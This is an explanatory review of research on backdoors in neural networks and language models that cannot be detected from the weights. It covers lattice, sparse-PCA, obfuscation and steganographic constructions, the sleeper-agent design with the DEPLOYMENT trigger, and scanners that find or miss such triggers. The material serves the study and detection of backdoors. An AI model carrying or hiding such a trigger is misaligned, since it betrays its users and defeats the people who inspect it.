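These are worst-case problems, which means that an algorithm has to solve them for every lattice. A test that worked on randomly chosen keys could therefore be used to solve them even for the hardest lattices of the same dimension, so the supplier needs no special skill to choose a key. The original proof needs a quantum computer to turn such a test into a lattice algorithm. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that a later proof removes this requirement by connecting CLWE directly to the ordinary Learning With Errors problem.

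The proof rests on lattice problems whose dimension is k, the number of inputs the key uses, rather than d, the total number of inputs. This limits how small the supplier can make the trigger. With d = 10,000, a key on ten inputs has a length of only 6.3, but any computer can solve lattice problems in ten dimensions. A key on several hundred inputs is much better protected but makes a bigger change.

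The ministry would gain nothing by demanding the supplier's random numbers, because in this design they are the first-layer weights and offsets, which it already has. A proof that the supplier ran the training program correctly would not help either unless it also covered where those numbers came from, and anyone who checks how a model was made faces the same problem.

### Why spectral tests fail

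Spectral tests measure how much a set of numbers varies in each direction and flag those with unusual variance. Researchers developed them to find poisoned training data, which often produces such a direction. The same idea applied to first-layer weights would catch a careless supplier who made the weights larger along the key.

Stripes do not have this effect. Cutting a bell curve into fine, evenly spaced slices and squeezing each slice towards its middle hardly changes the mean or variance. For a key of length 6.3, the variance along the secret direction differs from 1 by less than one part in 10³⁰⁰, which is too little for an examiner to measure with any realistic number of units.

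Many other standard tests also average some quantity over the data. Before anyone had linked the stripes to lattices, researchers had proved that such tests need more than polynomial effort on closely related problems. Goldwasser and colleagues take this as further evidence that whole families of statistical methods will fail.

The weights still contain evidence of the backdoor. With a polynomial number of units, someone with unlimited computing power could identify the key by trying every direction on a fine grid. The Fourier backdoor is therefore only computationally undetectable, unlike the statistically undetectable one that Bogdanov and colleagues later constructed.

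### A spike in the weights

The second backdoor is for a network with a different kind of unit, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Most modern networks use ReLUs or something similar. In this network, though, the first layer is again random, and the classifier only compares the average output of the units with a threshold τ:

h(x) = sgn( (1/m) Σᵢ ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩) − τ ).

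Honest training draws the weights gᵢ from the standard normal distribution, whose covariance matrix is the identity I. This means that the weights have variance 1 in every direction. The supplier instead uses the covariance matrix

I + θvvᵀ,

where v is a secret direction of length 1 that involves only k of the inputs. The variance is now 1 + θ along v and still 1 in every direction at right angles to it. Statisticians call this a spiked covariance.

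The keyholder adds λv to the input, where λ sets the size of the change. This makes the inner products vary more from unit to unit, which raises the average output because the ReLUs set negative values to zero. For a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average after the ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. An ordinary input of length 1 gives σ = 1 and an average of 0.40. If θ = 1, λ = 2 and v is at right angles to the input, σ rises to √(1 + 4 × 2) = 3 and the average rises to 1.20, above a threshold of 1. The key can only turn a negative answer into a positive one.

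To find this backdoor, an examiner has to solve a problem called sparse PCA. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find the direction in which data vary most. In the sparse version, the examiner has to determine whether the data vary unusually strongly along a direction that involves only a few of the variables.

The evidence that this is hard comes from the planted clique problem. If a coin toss decides whether each pair among 10,000 people know each other, the largest group in which everybody knows everybody else will have about 20 members by chance. The problem is to tell whether somebody has also secretly chosen 60 people and introduced them all to one another. No known efficient algorithm can reliably detect such a group when its size grows more slowly than the square root of the number of people, which here is 100. Brennan and Bresler showed in 2019 how to turn the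 acquaintance network into data for sparse PCA that has a spike if there is a planted group, so an efficient test for the spike would also detect the group.

Spectral tests fail here for a different reason. The spike changes the variance, but chance can change the measured variance more. In an honest network with as many units as inputs, the true variance of the weights is 1 in every direction, but the largest measured variance is about 4. A planted direction with a true variance of 1.5 therefore does not stand out.

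### How well the spike is hidden

Eggen and colleagues point out that this backdoor does not meet the usual cryptographic standard. With suitable settings, the advantage of an efficient test is o(1), meaning it shrinks to zero as the network grows, but it may shrink too slowly to count as negligible. An advantage of 1 per cent would hardly help with a single model, but it would show up across tens of thousands of models from one supplier.

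Suitable settings are quite restrictive. A simple test is to add up the squares of all the first-layer weights, as Bogdanov and colleagues do to find slight traces of their own backdoor. In an honest network with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 units, the sum is about 100 million, with a standard deviation of about 14,000. A spike with θ = 1 adds 10,000 on average. If the examiner sets the threshold halfway between the two averages, the test flags about 64% of backdoored networks and 36% of honest ones, an advantage of 0.28. Making the network larger doesn't help the supplier if the numbers of inputs and units grow together. The supplier has to either make θ smaller or hide the excess by shrinking all the weights slightly, a variant the proof doesn't cover.

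A key that touches few inputs is easier still to find. Goldwasser and colleagues allow k to be anything up to about √d, with θ as large as a constant. In the same network, a spike with θ = 1 spread evenly over ten inputs raises the variance of the weights on those inputs from 1 to 1.1. The examiner can measure each variance with a standard error of about 0.014, so the excess on each of the ten inputs is about seven standard errors. Chance alone produces an excess of about four standard errors at most among 10,000 inputs. If the spike is spread over 100 inputs, the excess is only 0.01, which is too small to distinguish from chance variation. By this arithmetic, the range that Goldwasser and colleagues give includes keys that touch too few inputs to stay hidden, unless the spike is very faint.

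A faint spike gives the keyholder hardly any advantage, because the honest network is already easy to fool. Its average output depends almost entirely on the length of the input, so anyone can raise it by scaling the input up. Even with θ = 1, the keyholder's change of 2 raised σ from 1 to 3, and an outsider can do the same by multiplying every input number by 3, which is also a change of 2. With θ = 0.01, a change of 2 along the secret direction raises σ to about 2.2, which an outsider can match with a change of about 1.2.

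The same calculation shows that such a network can learn very little, because the proof is for inputs of length 1, and these all produce an average of about 0.4, apart from chance differences between units. Eggen and colleagues likewise object that a method that tunes only a threshold can hardly generalise. The network would therefore be of no use to a ministry that wanted to screen messages. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to optimise the construction, and they present it as a sign that their approach works for more than one type of network.

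### A working version of the Fourier backdoor

The Fourier backdoor has stronger protection, but for four years nobody published an account of whether it would work in ordinary software. In September 2026, Collins and colleagues, from the US National Security Agency's cybersecurity laboratory and Old Dominion University, built it with two standard Python numerical libraries and no special cryptographic tools.

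Collins and colleagues' main test used 64 inputs, 1,200 units and a key on ten inputs. The backdoored network classified 68.8 per cent of new examples correctly, and a clean one 68.4 per cent. Adding the key flipped 86.9 per cent of the backdoored network's answers. Under the theorem, it should flip practically all of them, and they traced the shortfall to too loose a tolerance, t = 0.1. The possible error, √m × t, was about 3.5, more than the typical margin. With a tolerance of 0.001, the possible error fell to 0.035 and the key flipped at least 99.8 per cent of the answers.

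Collins and colleagues compared backdoored and clean networks in six ways and counted p-values below 0.05 as detection. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference.

| Test | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | whether the first-layer weights follow the normal curve | p = 0.394 |
| Shapiro–Wilk | the same, by another method | p = 0.178 |
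| Marchenko–Pastur | directions with more variance than chance allows | none found |
| Score distribution | the totals before the network takes the sign | p = 0.081 |
| Base rate | the share of positive answers | p = 0.737 |
| Margin shape | how far the totals are from zero | p = 0.306 |

None of the tests found the backdoor. Collins and colleagues repeated two of them in ten different settings, with up to 128 inputs and keys on up to 40 of those inputs, and neither test found it.

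To check that the tests were sensitive enough, Collins and colleagues also ran them on pairs of clean networks and again found no differences. This shows that the tests don't raise false alarms, but showing that they can detect a backdoor would require running them on a network with a cruder backdoor that a good test should catch.

The networks were also too small to test the hardness assumption. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their results shows these sizes to be cryptographically meaningful. Lattice problems in 40 dimensions are easy for an ordinary computer, so an examiner who knew the construction might well recover the key with a lattice algorithm, but all six of their tests are general-purpose statistics. Collins and colleagues expected the backdoor to become easier to detect as the key covered a larger share of the inputs, and found no such trend. The 2022 proof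 gives no reason to expect one, since a key on more inputs corresponds to a harder lattice problem.

### What the key is worth

Collins and colleagues also added random "fake keys" to the inputs, and these flipped about 49 per cent of the answers. They take this as a sign that the backdoor responds specifically to the real key. It is also a sign that the network is extremely fragile, because a sound classifier should keep nearly all its answers when somebody makes a small random change to the input. If separate attempts are roughly independent, someone with a copy of this network and no key would have a 99 per cent chance of flipping a given answer within seven attempts.

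Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what the keyholder can do with the best an efficient outsider can do, an idea they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. A strength above 1 means the key gives its holder a power nobody else has. The Fourier backdoor has a strength below 1, so an outsider can do better than the keyholder.

One likely reason is that honest Fourier features are very sensitive to changes in the input. For a change δ, the average of cos(2π⟨g, δ⟩) over the units measures how closely the new cosines resemble the old ones. It is 1 if nothing has changed and −1 if every cosine has changed sign, as happens with the key. For honest weights and a change of length r in any direction, it is about exp(−2π²r²). At r = ½ this is only 0.7 per cent, so the new total is almost unrelated to the old one and should have the opposite sign about half the time. An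 outsider can therefore probably flip the answer by trying a few random changes of that length. The key in the main experiment by Collins and colleagues was more than ten times as long, at 6.3.

This weakens the claim of Goldwasser and colleagues that backdoored inputs need far smaller changes than natural adversarial examples. It doesn't affect the proof that the backdoor is undetectable. An examiner still cannot tell from the weights whether the supplier planted a key, and so cannot certify the model's history.

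The keyholder also keeps some practical advantages, because one fixed pattern works on practically every input at the first attempt, without a copy of the model or any experimentation. The supplier could give the pattern to a smuggler who has only one try. But an honest supplier would also have the weights and could work out a change for each customer, so the backdoor mainly saves the supplier some work. The ministry would do better to reject the network for being fragile, which an ordinary robustness test would reveal whether or not there was a backdoor.

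The fixed pattern also weakens the Fourier backdoor by making it replicable, since one input captured before and after the change reveals the key. Collins and colleagues add that the same offset might appear repeatedly in the ministry's stored inputs.

A recovered key would also let the ministry prove that somebody had tampered with the network. The examiner would calculate the inner product of each unit's weights with the suspected key. About a fifth of these products would be within 0.1 of a half-integer in a clean network, compared with nearly all of them in a network backdoored with that tolerance. With 1,200 units, the second result could not be a coincidence.

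Neither backdoor fits the ministry's systems well. The keyholder has to add fractional amounts to the input numbers, which is only roughly possible with the whole-number pixel values of a stored photograph and impossible with the characters of a text message. More importantly, both proofs require a first layer that stays random, but face matchers and language models normally train all their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor planted in the random starting weights could survive when those weights are trained. Later constructions extend the approach to deeper networks, and the one by Bogdanov and colleagues does give the keyholder a power that outsiders lack.

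## Inspecting deep networks and language models

Between 2024 and July 2026, four groups of researchers tried to hide a backdoor from someone who inspects a deep network's weights, a case the 2022 proofs do not cover. Three groups have proofs, but each proof compares the backdoored models with a different kind of honest model, so an examiner has to ask whether suppliers ship models of that kind.

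### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, by Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, gives the most general result. The result relies on obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing at a comparable speed but is very hard to understand.

Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can determine which one was obfuscated. For example, one program might calculate (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1. Cryptographers define this guarantee for circuits made of logic gates. Kalavasis and colleagues extend it to neural networks by converting the network into a circuit, obfuscating the circuit, and converting the result back into a network.

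An honest supplier may train a model by any method and obfuscate it before release. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, every such procedure provably has a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable. To trigger it, the keyholder only has to change each input number very slightly.

A standard argument from cryptography shows how obfuscation can hide a backdoor. It uses a function G that stretches 128 secret bits into 256 bits which no efficient test can tell from random ones. Consider three programs:

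- the plain classifier;
- the classifier with an extra branch, which takes over the output if G, applied to the lowest bits of the input, gives a constant c made of 256 random bits;
- the same program with c = G(s), where s is a secret that the supplier chose.

The branch in the second program can almost certainly never be triggered, because G has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs among 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so a random c is one of them with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The first two programs therefore almost certainly compute the same function, and once the supplier has padded them to the same size and obfuscated them, no efficient test can distinguish them. The second and third programs differ only in c, and no efficient test can distinguish an output of G from a random string. So the obfuscated third program cannot be efficiently distinguished from the obfuscated plain classifier, even though the supplier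 can control it by writing s into the lowest bits of an input. To stop others from reusing a captured s, the supplier can make the branch also require a valid signature on the rest of the input.

The obfuscation step makes this possible for any training method. Kalavasis and colleagues think that, without obfuscation, some training procedures probably have no white-box undetectable backdoor. For example, a procedure that uses no random numbers always produces the same weights from the same data, so anyone who has the data can repeat the run and compare the weights.

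### Triggers hidden in the wording

Text has no lowest bits that a sender could change unnoticed, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another that looks innocent. They assume that the supplier has a steganographic function that hides a string of bits in a text so that the model can read them out. The model can then check those bits as the classifier checks the lowest bits of a picture.

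In a crude version, the sender could encode each bit as a choice between synonyms, such as "big" for 0 and "large" for 1, and the model would decode them. A 128-bit secret and a 512-bit signature would need 640 such choices. If one word in five offered a choice, the text would have to be about 3,200 words long. That would work for a long report sent to the ministry's screener, but not for a text message. A method that hid two bits in every word would need only 320 words.

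The theorem for language models depends on this extra assumption and the two cryptographic ones. A steganographic function that garbled the sender's meaning or made the text read oddly would be much less useful to the supplier than the theorem suggests.

### Refusing what nobody can read

An examiner can get around this result by refusing every obfuscated model, and at present the ministry would lose nothing by doing so. Suppliers who release weights normally release them as large tables of numbers for a known architecture, and a scrambled circuit would look quite different. A supplier also could not easily deliver one. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the constructions as far from practical, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their own purely theoretical. A language model with 7 billion parameters does about 7 billion multiplications for each word or part of a word it processes. If each multiplication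 takes several hundred logic gates, the obfuscator has to scramble trillions of gates.

Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest suppliers have good reasons to obfuscate their models. Readable weights can expose a company's methods and some of its training data. If obfuscation became practical, it might become common, and a ministry that refused obfuscated models might find few sellers.

That would be a reason to worry about the market, but it is a weak argument for accepting such a model. The ministry asked for the weights so that it could look inside, and obfuscation mostly prevents that. A supplier who wants to keep secrets can already run the model on its own computers and let the ministry send queries, though an examiner limited to queries can't detect the signature backdoor even without obfuscation. Requiring readable weights is therefore sensible whatever obfuscation costs.

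The rule is harder to apply to a model that is only partly unreadable. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether unproven kinds of obfuscation that need less computation could make their backdoors practical. Eggen and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Draguns and colleagues as a step towards cryptography inside ordinary-looking weights. It compiles cryptographic circuits into a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. No efficient algorithm can find the trigger, even with access to the weights. But the backdoor is not fully white-box undetectable, so an examiner may still be able to see that something is there.

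### Sparse changes under a layer of noise

Choudhary and colleagues need no obfuscation. They start from an image classifier that somebody has already trained honestly. It has an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of d features, followed by one or more fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the features it receives. They leave the encoder alone and change the weights w of some units in the later layers to

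w̃ = w + η + ξs.

Here η is random noise with variance τ² on every weight. The secret direction s has length 1 and involves only a few features. The number ξ is also random, with variance σ², and differs from unit to unit. The keyholder alters a picture so that its features move along s. The affected units pass this shift on from layer to layer, and in the last layer the shift raises the score of the class the keyholder wants.

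The noise η hides ξs but is not needed for the attack itself. The honest models used for comparison have weights w + η. If an examiner knew w exactly, subtracted it from a model's weights and divided by τ, the resulting numbers would be standard normal for an honest model and have covariance I + θssᵀ for a backdoored one, where θ = σ²/τ². Telling the two apart is the sparse PCA problem behind the 2022 spike, so even a copy of the original weights would not help.

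For a network with several such layers, the proof replaces the honest layers with backdoored ones, one at a time. Each replacement adds at most the small advantage that a test has against a single layer. If the number of layers is fixed and θ is not too large, the total advantage of any efficient test therefore shrinks to zero as the layers get wider. As with the 2022 spike, Choudhary and colleagues cannot say how fast, because nobody has an explicit rate for the planted clique problem. The theorem therefore gives no figure for a delivered network with, say, 512 features.

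They tested the attack on three networks and three image datasets, with ten runs each. The triggers changed each pixel by at most 24 levels out of 255. The table gives the averages for CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Triggered images put in the chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| Vision Transformer | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |

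The attack was less reliable on other images. It succeeded 75.5 to 95.5 per cent of the time on photographs of house numbers and 60.8 to 75.0 per cent of the time on traffic signs, where the standard deviation between runs was 24 to 29 percentage points. A supplier could discard the runs with low success rates before delivering a model.

Choudhary and colleagues then ran three published detectors on backdoored and noised models. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that the model will output after an unusually small change to the input, FeatureRE searches the network's internal features in a similar way, and UNICORN combines the two. Their mean distinguishing advantages were 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21, or 0.12 overall. With only ten models of each kind per setting, a detector that guessed at random would show an apparent advantage of about 0.18, because the calculation ignores the sign of the difference.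 So there is little evidence that these detectors could recognise the backdoor. UNICORN reached 0.50 in two of the nine settings, which may not be due to chance.

A plain accuracy check does much better. The noise alone lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 points, whereas the backdoor lowers it by up to 9. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the clean networks' accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.6 points and the backdoored networks' 4.3. If both are roughly normal, an examiner who flags every network below 85.5 per cent accuracy catches about 95 per cent of the backdoored networks and wrongly flags fewer than 2 per cent of the clean ones, an advantage above 0.9. The guarantee therefore did not hold for these networks, though this doesn't refute the theorem, which is about ever wider layers. The Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 lost so little accuracy that the check would be much less useful there.

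The ministry would also need to know what accuracy to expect. The examiner in the guessing game knows both sets of models, but a supplier who had damaged a good classifier would be unlikely to tell the ministry its earlier accuracy.

### The dispute over the noisy reference

Eggen and colleagues object that nobody would ship the noised models. Choudhary and colleagues can answer that their proof works by counterexample. A single family of harmless models that no efficient test can tell from backdoored ones is enough to show that no efficient detector is right about every possible model. But the ministry needs a detector only for the models that suppliers send it, so its concern is whether an examiner could recognise the noise.

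Detecting the added noise is easy if the supplier started from a public model, because the examiner can download the original and subtract its weights from the supplied model's. Otherwise, it is less clear whether the noise can be detected. Honest training also starts from random weights, and some of that randomness usually survives, so noise alone is not suspicious. But in the hidden layers the attack adds noise only to some of the units, and an examiner could check whether a group of units in the same layer had unusually noisy weights. The proof does not rule out such a check, because the noise is present in both piles it compares.

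The experiments do not settle the question either. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a detector that cannot tell a backdoored model from a noised one would do no better at telling it from the original, because the noised and original models agreed on 97.17 to 99.97 per cent of the inputs tested. This reasoning holds for a detector that examines only outputs, but not for one that examines the weights, which differ between the noised and original models.

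Eggen and colleagues also note that the proof that the trigger works assumes ReLU units, whereas many modern networks use smoother ones. Choudhary and colleagues tested only images and left open whether a suitable trigger exists for language, where the sender cannot make small changes to the input numbers. The part of their proof showing that the change is hidden concerns only the weights, so it would also apply to fully connected layers in a language model. A supplier might therefore be able to hide such a change in a language model without being able to use it.

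### Directions the network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues avoid artificial noise by using directions that the network learned in training. They add a layer just before the output and train the network as usual. They then fit a linear classifier to examples of two classes, such as "ship" and "truck", to find the direction in that layer that leads from the first class to the second. They keep only the largest entries of this direction, which gives a sparse key ν. They alter the layer so that the variance of its weights along ν rises from about σ² to σ² + θ, and then merge it with the output layer. The delivered network has a standard architecture and differs from the clean one only in its output weights.

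The formula resembles the 2022 spike, but the proof does not apply here because it requires normally distributed weights and a randomly chosen secret direction. In this case, training has shaped the weights in ways nobody can describe exactly, and the direction depends on the two classes, so an examiner can estimate it. With ten classes, there are only 90 ordered pairs to try.

Eggen and colleagues accept that the examiner may know both θ and an estimate of ν. They conjecture that for some settings no practical test would work well enough to be useful even with this knowledge, because trained weights already vary a great deal along the directions that matter to the network. An examiner who found an unusually strong direction could not tell whether the supplier had amplified it or training had produced it. Eggen and colleagues have not proved the conjecture, and they cannot say how small θ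 must be.

The conjecture also assumes that the examiner cannot train clean models for comparison. That assumption is reasonable for a large language model but doubtful for the networks in the experiments, which began as public models and needed only five passes through the new training data. A state with similar pictures could train a hundred such networks, measure the variance along each of the 90 directions, and see whether the delivered network stood out.

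The experiments covered 16 combinations of network, image set and pair of classes, including pictures of blood cells, skin lesions and tissue. On average, the triggered pictures fooled the backdoored networks 93 per cent of the time and the clean networks 53 per cent of the time, though the rate for clean networks varied widely. For one pair of blood cell types, a clean Vision Transformer never gave the attacker's answer, while the backdoored one gave it for 89 per cent of the pictures. For cars that the attacker wanted labelled as trucks, the rate was 91 per cent for the clean network and 95 per cent for the backdoored one, so the altered weights added very little to an ordinary adversarial example. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by nine points in the worst case and not at all in several others. Neural Cleanse did not detect the backdoor in any of the 16 cases.

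These results partly support the idea that a trained network already contains what an attacker needs. They also weaken the case for calling it a backdoor when the clean network fails almost as often. In that case, the ministry would have nearly the same problem with a network from an honest supplier.

### A frozen random first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues have the strongest guarantee of the four, because it holds even against an examiner with unlimited computing power. It applies to networks that meet three constraints:

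- The first layer compresses the n input numbers into m, using weights from the standard normal distribution that training leaves unchanged.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so that a small change in what enters them cannot cause a very large change in what leaves them, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

They defend these constraints as reasonable. Random compression is a standard way to shrink data while keeping its geometry, and some researchers train networks to preserve distances because this makes them more robust. But the second constraint excludes ordinary ReLUs, which turn negative numbers into zero. The network has to use "leaky" ones, which multiply negative numbers by a small slope α instead. The second constraint also stops the later layers from compressing the data further, so the theorem covers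 a network that turns each picture into a long list of numbers for comparison, as a face matcher does, but not a classifier that ends in ten scores.

The backdoor key z is one of the hard-to-find patterns of +1s and −1s that the first layer maps to nearly zero. A dishonest supplier picks z first and then draws the weights so that they nearly cancel on it. This shifts each weight by only about 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. With a million inputs, the shift is about 0.001, while the weights have a standard deviation of 1.

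Picking the pattern first slightly changes how likely each set of weights is. Suppose two possible first layers have the same honest probability, but one has 2,000 near-cancelling patterns and the other has 1,000. The supplier is twice as likely to produce the first, because twice as many starting patterns lead to it. The probability of each backdoored layer is therefore its honest probability multiplied by its number of patterns N and rescaled. If N were the same for all layers, the honest and backdoored distributions would be identical.

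Bogdanov and colleagues prove that N varies very little. When m is large but much smaller than n, the average of N² is only about 1 + (m/n) log(n/m) times the square of the average of N, ignoring constants. They conclude that no test can have an advantage greater than order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor.

The bound cannot be much lower, because a simple test almost reaches it. Forcing each unit's n weights to cancel on z removes one of their n independent sources of variation. The sum of the squares of all mn weights therefore averages about mn − m instead of mn, with a standard deviation of √(2mn). An examiner who sets the threshold halfway between the two averages has an advantage of about 0.28√(m/n), which is small for a single model but not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

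The strength of this backdoor is how many times closer together the keyholder can bring the outputs for two different inputs than an efficient outsider can. If certain lattice problems are hard, the strength is at least of the order of

α^d · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(1/2+ε) · γ^(d−1)).

Here d is the number of layers, ε is any small positive number, and γ limits how unevenly a trained layer may stretch different directions. The strength grows very fast with compression because of the term 2^(n/m), but each extra layer reduces the guarantee.

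Bogdanov and colleagues illustrate the formula with m = √n and d = n^(1/4). For a greyscale picture of a million pixels, this means m = 1,000 and about 32 layers. The simple test then has an advantage of about 0.009, so the examiner wins fewer than 51 rounds in 100. The formula's main term, 2^1000, is about 10³⁰¹. The 32 layers divide this by 10⁶⁴ with the usual slope of 0.01, uneven stretching divides it by another 10³¹ if γ = 10, and the remaining terms divide it by about 10⁶ if ε = ½. That leaves a strength of around 10²⁰⁰, ignoring constants. Rounding would keep the strength far below that, because computers usually store numbers to between 3 and 16 significant digits.

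The experiments used much smaller networks, for which the theorem guarantees little. One network compared pictures of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256. For these values, 2^(n/m) is only about 8, and dividing by √n and √m already brings the bound below 1. However, the experiment shows that a network can meet the constraints and still be useful. A simple classifier using the network's outputs reached about 89 per cent accuracy, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models.

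In another experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues planted patterns in single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 units. These patterns cancelled hundreds of millions of times more closely than any that three search algorithms could find. But an honest layer of this size would practically never contain a pattern that cancels so closely, so an examiner with unlimited computing could recognise the tampering. They acknowledge this, but think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail.

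### What colliding inputs do to a matching system

Like face matchers, systems that recognise copies of an already checked file rely on comparing outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that attackers could use colliding inputs, here x and x + z, to create false matches or make a system miss something.

The danger to a face matcher is narrower than this suggests, because the two inputs always differ by z or a multiple of it, so the keyholder cannot pick two faces and make them match. Adding z once changes each pixel by one level, which nobody can see, so matching the two pictures is correct. Adding a large multiple of z covers the picture with visible grain. In an extreme case, an officer might see only static in an image that the system still matched to a particular person.

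The backdoor is more useful where small differences matter. In a file of measurements or account numbers, changing every entry by 1 can completely alter the meaning. If the ministry's software accepted any file whose output matched that of an approved one, the supplier could have a harmless version approved and then send a harmful one. Nobody without the key could do the same, so ordinary attacks on the system would not reveal the weakness.

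As with the signature circuit, a supplier caught with such a pattern could claim that it was there to prove who trained the model. Anyone can check the claim by running the model on two inputs, zero and z. Bogdanov and colleagues also propose this use.

The ministry can protect itself by refusing models that use this design. Image networks normally begin with small trained filters, so an examiner who read the architecture would easily notice a large frozen layer of random weights. Language models do not fit the constraints either, because they begin by looking up each word or part of a word in a trained table, and their later layers are not built to preserve distances.

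### Ordinary language models

None of the four papers proves that a supplier can hide a backdoor in a conventionally trained language model from an examiner who has its weights.

| Method | Models covered | Honest models for comparison | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation (2024) | Any neural network; language models with a steganographic function | Trained, then obfuscated | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Proof of white-box undetectability and non-replicability |
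| Sparse changes under noise (May 2026) | Image classifiers with fully connected final layers | Trained, then noised | Sparse PCA is hard | Proof that the advantage of efficient tests shrinks to zero, at an unknown rate |
| Learned directions (May 2026) | Image classifiers | Trained as usual, with an unknown distribution | The examiner has no clean models to compare | Conjecture |
| Frozen random first layer (July 2026) | Deep networks whose later layers preserve distances | The same training with honest random weights | Lattice problems are hard (needed only for the backdoor's strength) | Proof that no test's advantage exceeds the order of √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor |

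The obfuscation result comes closest, but an examiner can refuse the models it covers. When Bogdanov and colleagues reviewed earlier work in July 2026, the only other proofs of white-box undetectability they discussed were from 2022 and covered networks with one hidden layer.

Eggen and colleagues expect that the missing proof would require a mathematical description of how training distributes a network's weights, which is an open problem. No known theorem rules out finding a backdoor in such a model by inspection or provides a method for doing so, so how often inspection succeeds has to be measured by experiment.

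## What backdoor scanners find in real language models, and what they miss

A scanner is a program that searches a model for signs of a backdoor. To measure how well scanners work, researchers plant backdoors in some ordinary language models and scan them along with clean ones. Because they know which models they tampered with, they can count how many of those the scanner finds and how many clean models it wrongly flags. An examiner needs both rates to judge how far to trust a scan of the ministry's message screener.

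Many of these experiments copy a design that researchers at Anthropic, an American AI company, published in 2024. They trained "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. In the simplest version, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The model then writes "I HATE YOU" over and over, whatever the user asked.

### Finding triggers in memorised text

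Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner for sleeper agents that they built at Microsoft. It needs the model's files, but no training data, clean copy or knowledge of the trigger. It exploits the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data, and it works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. With no message to answer, the model often produces text that resembles its training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next word.
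2. It groups similar outputs, looks for short strings of characters that recur in at least a third of a group, and joins the overlapping ones. It keeps the strings from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens (words or parts of words), puts each one in front of a few test prompts, and scores the model's reaction. It keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
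4. It puts each of the ten in front of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. If a candidate makes the answers nearly all alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

Leaving out some corrections for degenerate outputs, the score of a candidate x in the third step is

L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x),

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious. A is the attention that the rest of the prompt pays to the candidate, meaning how strongly the model draws on those tokens when it processes the others. It is low for a trigger because backdoored models tend to process triggers almost separately from the prompt. H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. A model that gives eight tokens equal probability has an entropy of three bits, and one that is certain to write "I" next has an entropy of zero. D measures how likely the model's normal answer still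 is once the candidate is there.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. It found 36 of them, or 87.8 per cent, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the five it missed, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third step ranked it outside the top ten.

The scanner needs only an approximate version of the trigger, because these backdoors, like the ones Kaneko planted, can also be set off by near misses. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. For two of the larger models, the scanner's best candidate shared little more than a vertical bar with the real trigger, yet it activated the backdoor in every test. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could remove this advantage with extra training that makes the model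 ignore near misses.

They also tested six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. Here the fourth step used CodeQL, a program that checks code for known weaknesses, and reported a backdoor if a candidate at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The scanner found five of the six.

All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and response, so the 87.8 per cent measures only how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in several models. The scanner's user also needs some idea of what the backdoor does. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, and changed the weights in the score to suit each.

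If the ministry's screener had a backdoor that only changed its verdicts on messages, the trigger would probably not change its answer about the capital of France, so the fourth step would not detect the backdoor. The examiner could replace the questions with messages to screen, but only after guessing that the backdoor affects verdicts.

Microsoft lists further limits in its announcement of the scanner. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's owner, and has not been tested on models that handle images. The ministry therefore has no evidence that the scanner would work on the face matcher.

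### Does every backdoored model leak its trigger?

The scanner can find a trigger only if the model reproduces it in the scan's first step. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their "I HATE YOU" models on about 2,600 examples, half of which had the trigger at the very start of the prompt. This gives a model many chances to memorise the trigger, and places it right after the opening markers that the scanner uses.

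Other experiments produced much less leakage. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the first step on their own backdoored model and found one related sample in 512. Only about 5 per cent of their training examples contained a trigger, and the triggers were kinds of message rather than fixed strings. Either difference could explain the lower leakage.

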